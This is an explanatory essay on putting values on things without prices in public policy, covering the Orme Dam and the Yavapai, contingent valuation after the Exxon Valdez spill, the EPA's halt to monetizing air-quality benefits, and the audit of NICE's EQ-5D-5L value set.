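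Roosevelt's promise is different because only Orme Dam would have broken it. The plans would have received different ratings on it, so it wouldn't have cancelled out. One Yavapai man asked Espeland, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'" The analysts left it out because they were counting predicted effects, and breaking a promise can be wrong whatever its effects. They could have added a criterion for it, but they would then have had to decide how much flood protection justifies breaking a promise, and the man presumably meant that no amount does.

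### Refusing to name a price

A Yavapai teenager summed up the community's position: "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." Residents told Espeland that being Yavapai involved a relationship with the particular land where their ancestors had lived and were buried. Neither money nor other land could replace it. In philosophical terms, they considered its value incommensurable.

Dobbin (1999), in a review of *The Struggle for Water*, notes that when the Yavapai said their land was not for sale, the New Guard mistook this for bargaining for more money. About a third of the community's voters in the 1976 referendum had been willing to sell. But some of them may have thought the dam was inevitable and wanted the best terms they could get, so the vote doesn't show how many people thought the land had a price.

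Espeland interprets the refusal using an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. He argues that part of having certain relationships is believing that they can't be exchanged for money. If a man would drop a friend for $10,000, people conclude that he was never really a friend, and they would conclude the same if his price were $10 million. Espeland argues that the Yavapai's relationship to their land was like this, because refusing to treat the land as something to exchange was part of being Yavapai. If she is right, the analysts would have misdescribed the land's value even if they had given it an enormous weight.

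Raz's account allows that people sometimes accept a loss. Someone who would be insulted by an offer of money to stay away from a spouse for a month might still take a job that requires a month away. Such a person objects to exchanging companionship directly for cash.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, offers a different explanation of why some choices are hard. Suppose someone can't say whether a career in law or in music would be better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the question, but often it doesn't. Raz takes this as a sign that the options are incommensurable, while Chang argues that they can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

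Chang argues for this by first comparing Mozart with a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly the more creative artist, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She thinks it implausible that one small improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither seems better and they don't seem exactly equal. Critics can reply that a series of small steps often does cross a boundary, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

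If Chang is right, an ordinary weighted score can't represent options that are on a par, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Her account fits the officials' choice better than the Yavapai's. An interior secretary weighing a city's safety against removing a people from their land might well have found the options on a par. Most Yavapai voters had no such difficulty choosing between their land and $33 million.

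Many economists and decision analysts would answer that officials can't avoid trade-offs by refusing to calculate them. If a government gives up a dam that is $100 million cheaper to spare a reservation, it acts as if sparing the reservation were worth at least $100 million. It would do better to state the figure openly so that people can challenge it. An essay on environmental decisions from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences adds that putting figures on costs can lead people to reassess the intangible values involved and choose differently. Analysis can also help separate arguments about ends from arguments about means, though the essay concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice and that people's values needn't simply add up.

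This reply is right about governments, since money spent on a more expensive dam can't be spent on clinics or schools. But a government that gives up $100 million has shown only that it would pay that much on one occasion, and that price reflects the government's values rather than the Yavapai's. If a community refuses $33 million, it may value the land at more than that, or it may be unwilling to sell at any price. Refusals of higher offers would raise the minimum price it might accept, but they wouldn't show which explanation is true.

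In practice, stating a figure may also weaken other kinds of claim, such as assertions of rights. Ascher and Steelman (2006) argue that these claims lose force as experts refine their valuations and cost-benefit analysis gains legitimacy. The Yavapai made such a claim when they appealed to Roosevelt's promise.

### Whether the study helped defeat the dam

Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports Indigenous peoples, warned in 1981 that the Orme Dam study would probably recommend building the dam because of the political and business interests involved. Instead, the results weakened the case for construction.

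According to The Christian Science Monitor, the Orme plan would cost $764 million. An alternative plan with a new dam, New Waddell, on an uninhabited stretch of the Agua Fria River would cost $746 million and provide essentially the same water storage and flood protection. The difference in flood levels was so small that the Army Corps of Engineers hadn't mapped it. The study's analysts predicted that relocation would have an "extraordinary and severe" impact on the Yavapai, with more illness, deaths, drug and alcohol abuse, and divorce. The analysts' categories may have missed what the land meant to the Yavapai, but they still produced strong evidence against relocating them.

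The Yavapai also made their case themselves. In September 1981 nearly a hundred of them walked 32 miles to the state capitol in Phoenix, in temperatures of up to 110°F, to re-enact the march of 1875. Television crews filmed old women walking in long dresses and new tennis shoes. At the capitol, tribal leaders gave the governor a statement written on bark, which they said would be hard for bureaucrats to file away. The official documents had left out most of the Yavapai's history, and the march brought it back into the public debate.

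By early October the governor's advisory committee had recommended New Waddell, citing the cost of the projects, the harm to the Indians and the likelihood that lawsuits would delay Orme Dam for years. On 6 November the interior secretary, James Watt, announced that the government would pursue a plan based on New Waddell and improvements to other dams.

In a review of *The Struggle for Water*, McCool credits both the tribe and "an alienated group of number-crunching bureaucrats" with stopping the dam. In *Lessons learned from a small native American community*, Espeland (2002) stresses both the law and the Yavapai's success in asserting their cultural difference. The march and the publication of the study's findings came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

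There is less evidence that the public values assessment made a difference. The bureau published it in 1981 as an appendix to the study. Espeland's 1994 article explains that the assessment turned preferences into numbers but doesn't report which plan scored highest, and the committee didn't refer to the assessment in any of its three stated reasons. The requirement to consider alternatives clearly mattered more. Espeland thinks that without it nobody would have devised the compromise, and the bureau would surely have built Orme Dam. But an agency can compare alternatives without scoring them. A list of each plan's cost, flood levels and number of people displaced would have shown that New Waddell was cheaper and displaced no Yavapai.

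New Waddell was $18 million cheaper, so officials never had to decide how much they would pay to keep the Yavapai on their land. The case would have been a better test of the scoring methods if Orme Dam had been much cheaper than the alternatives or had protected Phoenix much better. Officials would then have had to weigh the Yavapai's loss against a large benefit to other people, and the choice of weights could have decided the result.

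Water planners have kept using such methods. In 2021, the Bureau of Reclamation issued a new manual on them, *Trade-Off Analysis Methodology to Evaluate Alternatives for Water Resource Management*. Training slides from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) cover both qualitative and quantitative versions. In them, the Corps tells planners that success usually depends more on how they organise and run the process than on which technical method they choose.

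### How the dispute changed the Yavapai

Taking part in the study also affected how the Yavapai understood themselves. Many thought officials were describing their culture in "white man's" categories, and for years they had to explain to outsiders why these were wrong. Espeland found that explaining this made them more aware of what set them apart and better able to put it into words. One man told her that they had learned about themselves and their heritage by fighting for their land. She concludes that the attempt to put everyone's concerns on one scale may have strengthened, or even created, some of the values that people refused to trade.

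This is reactivity, but the Yavapai changed by rejecting the terms of the measurement, not by trying to improve their score like a student who avoids a hard course to protect a grade average. *Bureaucrats and Indians in a Contemporary Colonial Encounter* (2001) argues that the dispute altered the interests and identities of the Yavapai and of both groups of officials in the bureau.

Dobbin goes further and describes the Yavapai as a group that deliberately reinvented its heritage and seemed to see its unbreakable tie to the land as partly its own construction. The earlier history makes it unlikely that the land became priceless only when someone offered to buy it, as a sceptic could argue from Dobbin's description. Yavapai families returned from San Carlos as soon as the government let them, and the community resisted another threat of relocation in 1910, decades before anyone proposed the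 dam. The dispute probably changed how they explained their attachment more than how strongly they felt it. Espeland's evidence can't settle how much each changed, since it comes largely from what people told her during the struggle and after they had won.

The political effects are easier to see. The community celebrates its victory every November, and local news media began to cover events on the reservation that they would once have ignored. High Country News reports that in 1990 the tribe reached a settlement with the federal government that gave it 36,000 acre-feet of water a year, about half of it from the Central Arizona Project. Two years later, when federal agents raided the reservation's casino to seize gambling machines, residents barricaded them in. The tribal president told Espeland that fighting Orme Dam had helped them decide to resist.

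## Willingness to pay: pricing an oil spill and a statistical life

When the Bureau of Reclamation's economists priced the Fort McDowell Reservation, they could at least start from land prices. Economists working for American governments have also put dollar figures on clean air, a lower risk of dying and an Alaskan sound free of oil, none of which anyone sells.

Such figures go into cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money. Analysts normally value a gain at what its recipients would pay for it. If residents would together pay $10 million for a flood wall that costs $8 million, the wall passes. It passes even if rich landowners get the protection and poorer taxpayers bear the cost, because a dollar counts the same whoever pays it. Loomis (2014), in *Market and Non-Market Values of Water Resources and Non-Market Values of Hydropower*, recommends reporting concerns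 about distribution separately from the sum.

To value goods without a price, economists first look at what people buy. Carson (2012) explains in *Contingent Valuation* that analysts can estimate the value of a fishing site from what anglers spend to get there, and the value of a local amenity from the prices of otherwise similar houses. But if someone in Ohio is glad that an Alaskan wilderness exists and never plans to visit it, nothing they buy shows how much they value it. Economists call this passive-use value, and they measure it by asking people in surveys what they would pay. The method is called contingent valuation because the answers are contingent on the situation the survey describes.

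### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant this year, and each would pay $100 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. Dividing one person's $100 by the 0.00001 reduction in risk gives the same figure.

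The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death. None of these people has agreed to die for $10 million, and few could raise that much to escape certain death. The rate doesn't hold for large risks. It would value a 50% chance of death at $5 million, but hardly anyone who pays $100 for slightly cleaner air would accept that chance for that sum. The figure also doesn't show how much each person would pay. If 10,000 of the people offered $1,000 each and the other 90,000 offered nothing, the total would still be $10 million.

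Many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. If roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in return for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives $10 million. This assumes that the roofers know the risk and could have taken a safer job. According to Carson, surveys produce smaller values than wage studies, but of the same order of magnitude.

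Richer people can pay more to avoid a risk, so an analyst who applied the method strictly would assign a lower value to the lives of the poor. American agencies generally avoid this by using one figure for everyone. That figure has varied between agencies and, according to Newsday, between administrations. The Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023, while Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidelines start from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, before adjusting for inflation and income growth. In 2003 the EPA dropped an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at 37% less, after protests against what critics called a "senior death discount". The use of an equal value is therefore partly a political decision, added to the evidence on what people pay.

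### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Economists could use market data to price some of the losses, such as fishing crews' lost income. By one estimate, the lost recreation was worth only $4 million. But that year an appeals court ruled that governments could also claim for lost passive use, and the State of Alaska hired researchers to measure it.

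In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe spending 18 months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75%. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview describing the Sound, the spill and a plan to prevent another like it over the next ten years. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker, and each household would pay a one-time extra federal tax. The interviewers mentioned reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money. Then they asked people how they would vote if the plan cost their household a given sum.

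The team randomly assigned the amount each person was asked about. At $10, 67% of people voted for the plan. Support fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Each person also answered a follow-up question about a higher or lower amount. From both answers, the team estimated a median of about $30, the price at which half of households would vote yes. Multiplying this by roughly 90 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. Where two options seemed equally sound, the team chose the one likely to give a smaller total. For example, they counted "not sure" as a vote against and showed no photographs of oiled birds.

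Using the median was also cautious, and it made a large difference. The total that the public would pay is the mean multiplied by the number of households. In their 2003 article, Carson and colleagues calculate the lowest mean that fits the votes by counting everyone at the bottom of their range, so a person who accepted $30 but refused $60 counts as $30. The result is $53.60 per household, or $4.87 billion in total. Another statistical model gives $7.19 billion. Fewer than 9% of respondents would pay more than $250, but they account for about $22 of the $53.60. Totals based on the same interviews can therefore differ widely, depending largely on how the analyst treats a small number of people with high values.

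In theory, the damages from the spill equal the compensation the public would accept for it, because the public already owned the Sound's wildlife. Carson and colleagues instead asked what people would pay, because people tend to find the idea of selling a public resource implausible. This lowers the estimate, since a household's income limits what it can pay but not what it can demand in compensation. A household can also refuse to sell, as the Yavapai did.

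Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991 for $1 billion, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent on cleanup and restoration. Carson writes that Exxon had seen the survey's results before it settled. But the final report to Alaska's attorney general, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues' *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992), came out a year after the deal, and it is hard to tell how much the survey's estimate influenced the settlement. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. In its cost-benefit analysis, it used the settlement, which lawyers had negotiated, to estimate the value of the coastal damage that the programme would prevent.

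### The bird experiment

Exxon expected Alaska to use a survey like this in court, and it paid economists to test the method. The best-known result comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which asked shoppers at malls what they would pay to prevent migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group considered 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

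William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test. The researchers differ in their recollections of how independent they were. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote that Exxon had no influence on the choice of topics, but Desvousges recalled that the team had responded to a list of research ideas from the company.

Critics of contingent valuation concluded that the shoppers were naming a sum that would give them the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, rather than pricing the birds. People give $20 to a charity in much the same way, without calculating what it will achieve.

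Defenders blamed the questionnaire, which told people that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population, 20,000 were less than 1%, and 200,000 were about 2%. Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have given the same answers, because the population would survive in every case. He cites a 2008 repeat by Michael Hanemann, another member of the Alaska team, who used the same mall setting but compared losses of 1% and 10% of the birds. People offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

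This is a good explanation of the original result, but it doesn't establish what the payments measured. Someone who cares whether the population survives has little reason to pay more to save 2% of it than 1%, while someone who cares about each bird's suffering should want to pay much more to prevent 200,000 deaths than 2,000. An average payment doesn't show which concern people had. The percentages also don't explain a companion experiment that attracted much less attention, in which Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay similar amounts to reduce the effects of small oil spills and of all spills.

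### The NOAA panel's rules

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for damage claims under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, so it asked a panel chaired by the Nobel economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could rely on such surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) found the bird result hard to explain as a consistent set of choices. They also doubted that an average household would really pay even $5 to prevent each of the many possible kinds of environmental damage, since the payments could add up to a large part of its income.

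They nevertheless concluded that a careful survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". A court would still have to weigh it against other evidence. For a survey to qualify, researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and describe the damage accurately. They should ask people to vote for or against paying a stated price, because people have little experience of naming the most they would pay and can exaggerate without consequence. Before the vote, interviewers should remind people of similar places that remain undamaged and of other things they could do with the money. They should also let respondents decline to vote, and ask those who do vote to explain their choice.

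The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would judge a survey unreliable if, among other faults, many people refused to answer or the results didn't vary adequately with the size of the damage. The Alaska team had already followed most of these rules, but hadn't asked separate groups about spills of different sizes. Carson and colleagues point out that people who expected a worse spill were willing to pay more. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since people who care more about the coast may also expect worse damage.

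Arrow and colleagues also proposed an easier task for the public. Market researchers had found that surveys were better at measuring relative demand than absolute demand, so the panel suggested that the government first value a few reference spills, perhaps through a jury of experts. Later surveys could ask people whether they would pay more to prevent a new spill than to prevent a reference spill, or whether the amount would fall between those for two reference spills. The dollar values would then come mostly from the experts.

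### Protest answers

Some people object to the question itself. In the Alaska survey, before anyone asked why they were unwilling to pay, about 18% said that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the whole plan. Economists call this a protest answer, because a no vote then reflects a view about who is responsible and may not show how much the person values the Sound.

Analysts can drop the protesters, count them as unwilling to pay, or estimate what they would have paid without the objection. Dropping them assumes that they value the Sound about as much as everyone else, while counting them as unwilling treats a moral objection as a lack of interest. Carson and colleagues used the votes as cast for their main estimate, then tried removing the effect of the objection statistically. This raised the median from $30 to $37, an increase of more than $600 million across 90 million households.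 Arrow and colleagues warn that researchers who discard protests and other awkward answers may end up with a sample of interested, specially instructed "quasi-experts".

Some people who reject a programme even at no cost might pay to stop it. Analysts also usually assume that these people place no value on the programme, as Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2014) note in *Non-Market Values for Alternative Operations of the Glen Canyon Dam*. In a pilot survey about the dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, the researchers therefore let some respondents choose between changing its operation and leaving it alone, then asked about paying for the option they preferred.

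That design still doesn't accommodate someone who thinks that nobody should buy or sell the thing in question. Loomis found only two studies of the economic value that Native Americans place on natural resources. He reports an emphasis in the literature on valuing small changes in access to these resources rather than their total value. This limit is sensible, but it excludes cases like Orme Dam, where a community faced losing most of its land.

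### Opinions people form while answering

Survey researchers had long suspected that some people have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. In papers from 1964 and 1970, the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. So many people changed sides, with so little pattern, that Converse concluded that a minority held a stable view and the rest answered more or less at random. He called such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability even among people with real opinions.

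The wording of a question can hide whether respondents have an opinion. Arrow and colleagues report that close to a quarter of people choose "don't know" on most attitude questions if the interviewer offers it, but pick a side if the interviewer doesn't. This was one reason to let respondents decline to vote.

Psychologists found that people with apparently clear preferences can also contradict themselves in a predictable way. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

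| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose to play the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal. People seem to focus on the near-certainty of winning when they choose, and on the $16 prize when they name a price. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, suspected a flaw in the experiments and ran their own in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. An analyst who wants to know which bet people value more gets opposite answers from two reasonable procedures.

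Slovic argued in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) that people often build a preference while answering, using whatever the task makes prominent. This is a more serious problem for a survey than random answers. Random errors partly cancel out in a large sample, although coin-toss votes pull every result towards 50%. If the format steers most people the same way, a larger sample only makes a biased figure look more precise. Likewise, when AI raters contradict themselves, collecting more ratings can reduce random error but not a bias most of them share.

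In the Alaska survey, support fell as the price rose, which would not happen if people answered at random. Another organisation repeated the questionnaire two years later and got almost identical results, so the survey was clearly measuring something stable. Part of that stability may have come from the script, because interviewers who read out the same script would influence the answers in the same way both times.

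### Hausman and his critics

In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published Carson's defence of the method and an attack by Jerry Hausman in the same issue. Hausman had edited the papers from a conference that Exxon sponsored. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) concluded that the method had gone from dubious to hopeless. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, that they demand far more in compensation than they would pay for the same thing, and that their answers change too little with the size of what they are valuing. In his view, respondents often have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

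The evidence that people overstate what they would pay is mixed. Carson, who has worked for governments on damage claims for decades, cites a review of experiments in which some people only said what they would pay and others actually had to pay. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amounts were 35% higher. He thinks these experiments have little relevance because the experimenters tell people that their answers will have no effect, whereas a good survey persuades them that officials may use the results and make everyone pay. In another review, he and his colleagues compared survey values with estimates from behaviour such as travel spending. Across 616 comparisons, the survey values were 11% lower on average. But these comparisons involved goods that people use in some way. For pure passive use, there is no behaviour to check the surveys against, so it is hard to know whether the reassuring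 result still applies.

The evidence favors the defenders over critics who claim that surveys never detect the size of the good. Carson found 30 experiments in which people would pay significantly more for the larger of two goods. In two large surveys, one about DDT off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia, the amount people would pay almost doubled for the larger good. These results show that people noticed the difference in size, but not that their answers changed by the right amount. Economists were still disputing what counts as an adequate response when *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) answered another critique by Desvousges and others.

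Hausman wants surveys to pass a stricter test, that the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. He imagines asking one group about saving Prince William Sound and a second group, told that the first sound is already safe, about saving a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound. A third group considers both together. If the first two groups would pay $30 each, the third should pay about $60, but Hausman expects an answer not much above $30. Carson objects that the second group has to imagine having already received and paid for the first sound. He adds that students in an experiment failed the same test with coffee and pizza. If so, the inconsistency isn't limited to surveys, but it is still a problem for a government that values fifty programmes separately and adds up the results.

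The Alaska survey is good evidence that many Americans would have paid something to protect a place they would never see, but much weaker evidence that the loss was $2.8 billion rather than half or twice as much. *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013), a reply to Hausman by Timothy Haab and colleagues, argues that economists shouldn't dismiss the method but that plenty of work remains. Boyle, from the bird study, and Hanemann, from the Alaska team, had been opponents, but both later helped to write *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* (2017), which was meant to be more comprehensive than the NOAA panel's guidelines.

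### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

Carson argues that the alternative to a survey is often to value passive use at zero, which is "never likely to be the right choice". Hausman replies that "no number" is better than a bad one. Officials can estimate the cost of restoring a damaged habitat, and Congress can decide without a survey. A missing number amounts to zero when an analyst compares total costs with total benefits, because the analyst has nothing to enter for it, but members of Congress can still give weight to something that has no price.

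The EPA recently removed some well-established prices from its calculations. In an analysis of a new rule on gas turbines and similar equipment, published on 12 January 2026, the agency said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The rule itself weakened limits on pollution from turbines at power plants, according to WGBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

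These benefits had often been large. Newsday reports that the EPA under President Biden expected a stricter limit on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and to yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. At a rounded $10 million per statistical life, preventing 4,500 deaths would be worth $45 billion.

The EPA's reasons resemble Hausman's. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that pollution is lower. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes a spokesperson replying to critics that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". The agency said it would resume monetizing once updated models met rigorous standards. However, Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in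 the turbine rule, monetized or not. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that using a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

Uncertain benefits can be reported as a range. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis put the turbine rule's health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. If a rule with those benefits cost industry $50 million a year, an invented figure, the result would lie between a net loss of $23 million and a net gain of $42 million, and officials would have to admit that they didn't know whether the rule was worth its cost. Leaving out the health benefits would give a loss of $50 million, which looks more certain but is outside the range implied by the agency's estimate.

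How much a missing dollar value matters depends on the law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, so the omission matters less there. When the agency sets emission limits for equipment such as turbines, the Clean Air Act requires it to take cost into account.

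## Health-state value sets: public preferences used to ration care

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the National Health Service should pay for, compares drugs in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, a year in a state valued at 0.7 is 0.7 of a QALY, and being dead counts as zero. NICE can use QALYs to compare a cancer drug that adds a few months of life with a migraine drug that adds none. A single figure for a statistical life, like the EPA's, is little help in choosing between them.

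A drug that gives someone four more years in a state valued at 0.7 produces 2.8 QALYs. So does a drug that lifts someone from 0.7 to 0.9 for fourteen years. If either drug costs £70,000 more than the existing treatment, each extra QALY costs £25,000, the bottom of NICE's current threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000. NICE gives more weight to QALYs gained in severe conditions, multiplying them by 1.2 or 1.7.

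Researchers usually measure patients' health states with a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. Their answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit codes. A patient with the code 23245 has slight problems walking, moderate problems washing or dressing, slight problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, and extreme anxiety or depression. The questionnaire has no item on sleep, hearing or fatigue, so a treatment that improves these raises the score only if it also changes an answer to one of the five questions.

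Because a code doesn't show how bad a health state is overall, health economists interview members of the public and build a value set, which assigns a number to every code.

### Trading years of life for health

The interviews use a method called time trade-off. The interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the person would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live a shorter life in full health. A computer varies the length of the healthy life, in steps as small as six months, until the person finds the two lives about equally good. For example, someone might prefer ten years in poor health to five healthy years, but prefer eight healthy years to the ten in poor health. If the two lives seem about equal at seven healthy years, the person would give up three of the ten years to avoid the health state, so its value is 7/10, or 0.7.

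Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state described. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives. If someone finds five healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state, the value is (5 − 10)/10, or −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, for a person who would give up all ten healthy years, so the method can't record a stronger aversion.

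An analyst who uses these values assumes that a state worth 0.7 over ten years is also worth 0.7 over one year or thirty, though someone might tolerate severe pain for a year and find ten unbearable. The answers also reflect attitudes to death as well as judgements about health, so a parent who won't give up a day of life before the children are grown will value an unpleasant state at 1. As with the oil spill survey, many people probably form a preference only when the interviewer asks for one.

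### From 86 states to 3,125

*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) presents the first EQ-5D-5L value set for England. Between November 2012 and May 2013, interviewers visited a random sample of adults at home, and 996 people, just under half of those invited, completed the questions. Each person valued ten health states by time trade-off and chose the better state in each of seven pairs.

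The time trade-off questions covered only 86 states. To fill in the rest, the team fitted a model that starts at 1 and makes a deduction for each problem. It has 20 possible deductions, one for each level below "no problems" on each of the five dimensions. For the code 23245 they are:

| Dimension | Level | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Slight | 0.058 |
| Self-care | Moderate | 0.080 |
| Usual activities | Slight | 0.050 |
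| Pain or discomfort | Severe | 0.276 |
| Anxiety or depression | Extreme | 0.289 |
| **Value of the state** | | **1 − 0.753 = 0.247** |

The steps between levels are uneven. Moving from moderate to severe pain lowers a health state's value by 0.192, while moving from severe to extreme anxiety or depression lowers it by only 0.004. People may see little difference between severe and extreme anxiety or depression, or they may have been unsure which word meant something worse.

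This kind of model assumes that problems add up. But *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (2019), a report for NICE by the economist Denzil Fiebig, cites Australian studies in which the first dimension to reach the worst level lowered the value a great deal and further ones lowered it less. The model also averages people who disagree, so if one person dreads pain most and another dreads depression most, the value set reflects neither view. Charles Manski, an econometrician who advised NICE at the same time, objected that the model lets people differ in how strongly they react to bad health but gives everyone the same relative weights. In *NICE Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* (2019), he says this assumption would have been acceptable in the 1970s and 1980s.

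### The audit

The new values differed a good deal from those NICE was using, which came from interviews in the early 1990s with the older three-level questionnaire. The old set valued about a third of all health states as worse than being dead, compared with 5% in the new one. Because a switch could affect hundreds of decisions, the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review, and Devlin's team handed over its raw data and 82 files of code.

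Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, report serious faults in both. Some pairs of states have an obvious order, because one is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Even after the team excluded the 84 people with the least plausible answers, 47% of the rest got this order wrong, or gave both states the same value, in more than a fifth of their tasks. About a quarter valued some other state below 55555, the worst possible state. People who said they found the task difficult gave fewer bad answers, and the reviewers suspect that those who found it easy weren't trying.

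They also found that the statistical model had no unique solution, and that the simulation used to fit it never settled on stable estimates. The designers had left out every pair of states with an obvious right answer, so the choices between pairs couldn't be checked in the same way as the time trade-offs, and someone who clicked at random would have gone unnoticed.

Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, who produced the value set, rejected most of this criticism in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (2020). They noted that the reviewers' longest list of anomalies, which covered 94% of participants, included answering only in whole years. It also included tied values, although someone may sensibly refuse to give up any time to avoid a slight problem with walking. By a more conventional definition, 57% of people in the new study had been inconsistent at least once, compared with 75% in the study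 behind the old values, which nobody had ever formally audited. Van Hout and colleagues also reported that the errors were spread evenly around the model's predictions and that other models gave similar results.

The comparison with the old study is a good reason to distrust the old values, but it doesn't make the new data any better. The even spread of errors is also weak evidence, because a fitted model tends to leave errors centred on zero even when the answers share a bias. There was reason to suspect such a bias, since Devlin and colleagues had themselves reported that the share of states valued as worse than dead depended on the interviewer, although all 48 interviewers had a day's training and the team checked their data at least weekly.

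NICE asked four outside experts for advice. Manski thought the study should count as a pilot. He found it "startling" that the paired questions didn't specify how long the health states would last, since a person might choose differently for a day than for ten years. Fiebig, who was more sympathetic, saw no proof that the faults had biased the values much, and he showed that one of the team's simpler models gave nearly the same results except for the worst state. He couldn't say whether the value set was right because there was no gold standard to compare it with, but he advised against using it and wanted new data to "restore trust".

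In its 2019 *Position statement*, NICE told drug companies and others not to use the England set. They could keep using the five-level questionnaire, but had to convert the answers to the old three-level values. The Office of Health Economics, the London institute where Devlin and Shah had worked on the set, accepted in *NICE and EuroQol Research Foundation to Support New EQ-5D-5L Valuation Study* that the doubts had made NICE's use of it "untenable".

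### The set NICE adopted in 2026

The replacement value set did not appear until 2026. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,200 interviews across the four nations of the UK, 92% of them by video call. The team dropped the paired choices and used only time trade-off, covering 102 health states. Participants could point out answers they would reconsider, and the team excluded those answers. An independent group checked the data at several preset points, then checked the modelling.

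NICE adopted the new set on 27 August 2026. Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, used it and the rejected England set to score the same 7,169 people from a 2017 health survey. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885. But people who described their health as very bad averaged 0.243 on the new set and 0.313 on the rejected one, and the worst state was valued at −0.567 on the new set and −0.285 on the rejected one. A set can therefore seem reasonable on average and still be disputable for the sickest people. The gap doesn't prove that the England set was wrong, because the studies behind the two sets differ in their years, populations, tasks and models.

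Compared with the old three-level values, the new set gives most patients higher scores and places mild and moderate states closer together. In an invented example, a drug that costs £3,000 a year moves patients from 0.70 to 0.85 on the old scale, and from 0.82 to 0.90 on the new one. The yearly gain drops from 0.15 to 0.08, and the cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to £37,500, which is above NICE's range. A drug that instead keeps the same patients alive for another year in the untreated state now produces 0.82 of a QALY, up from 0.70.

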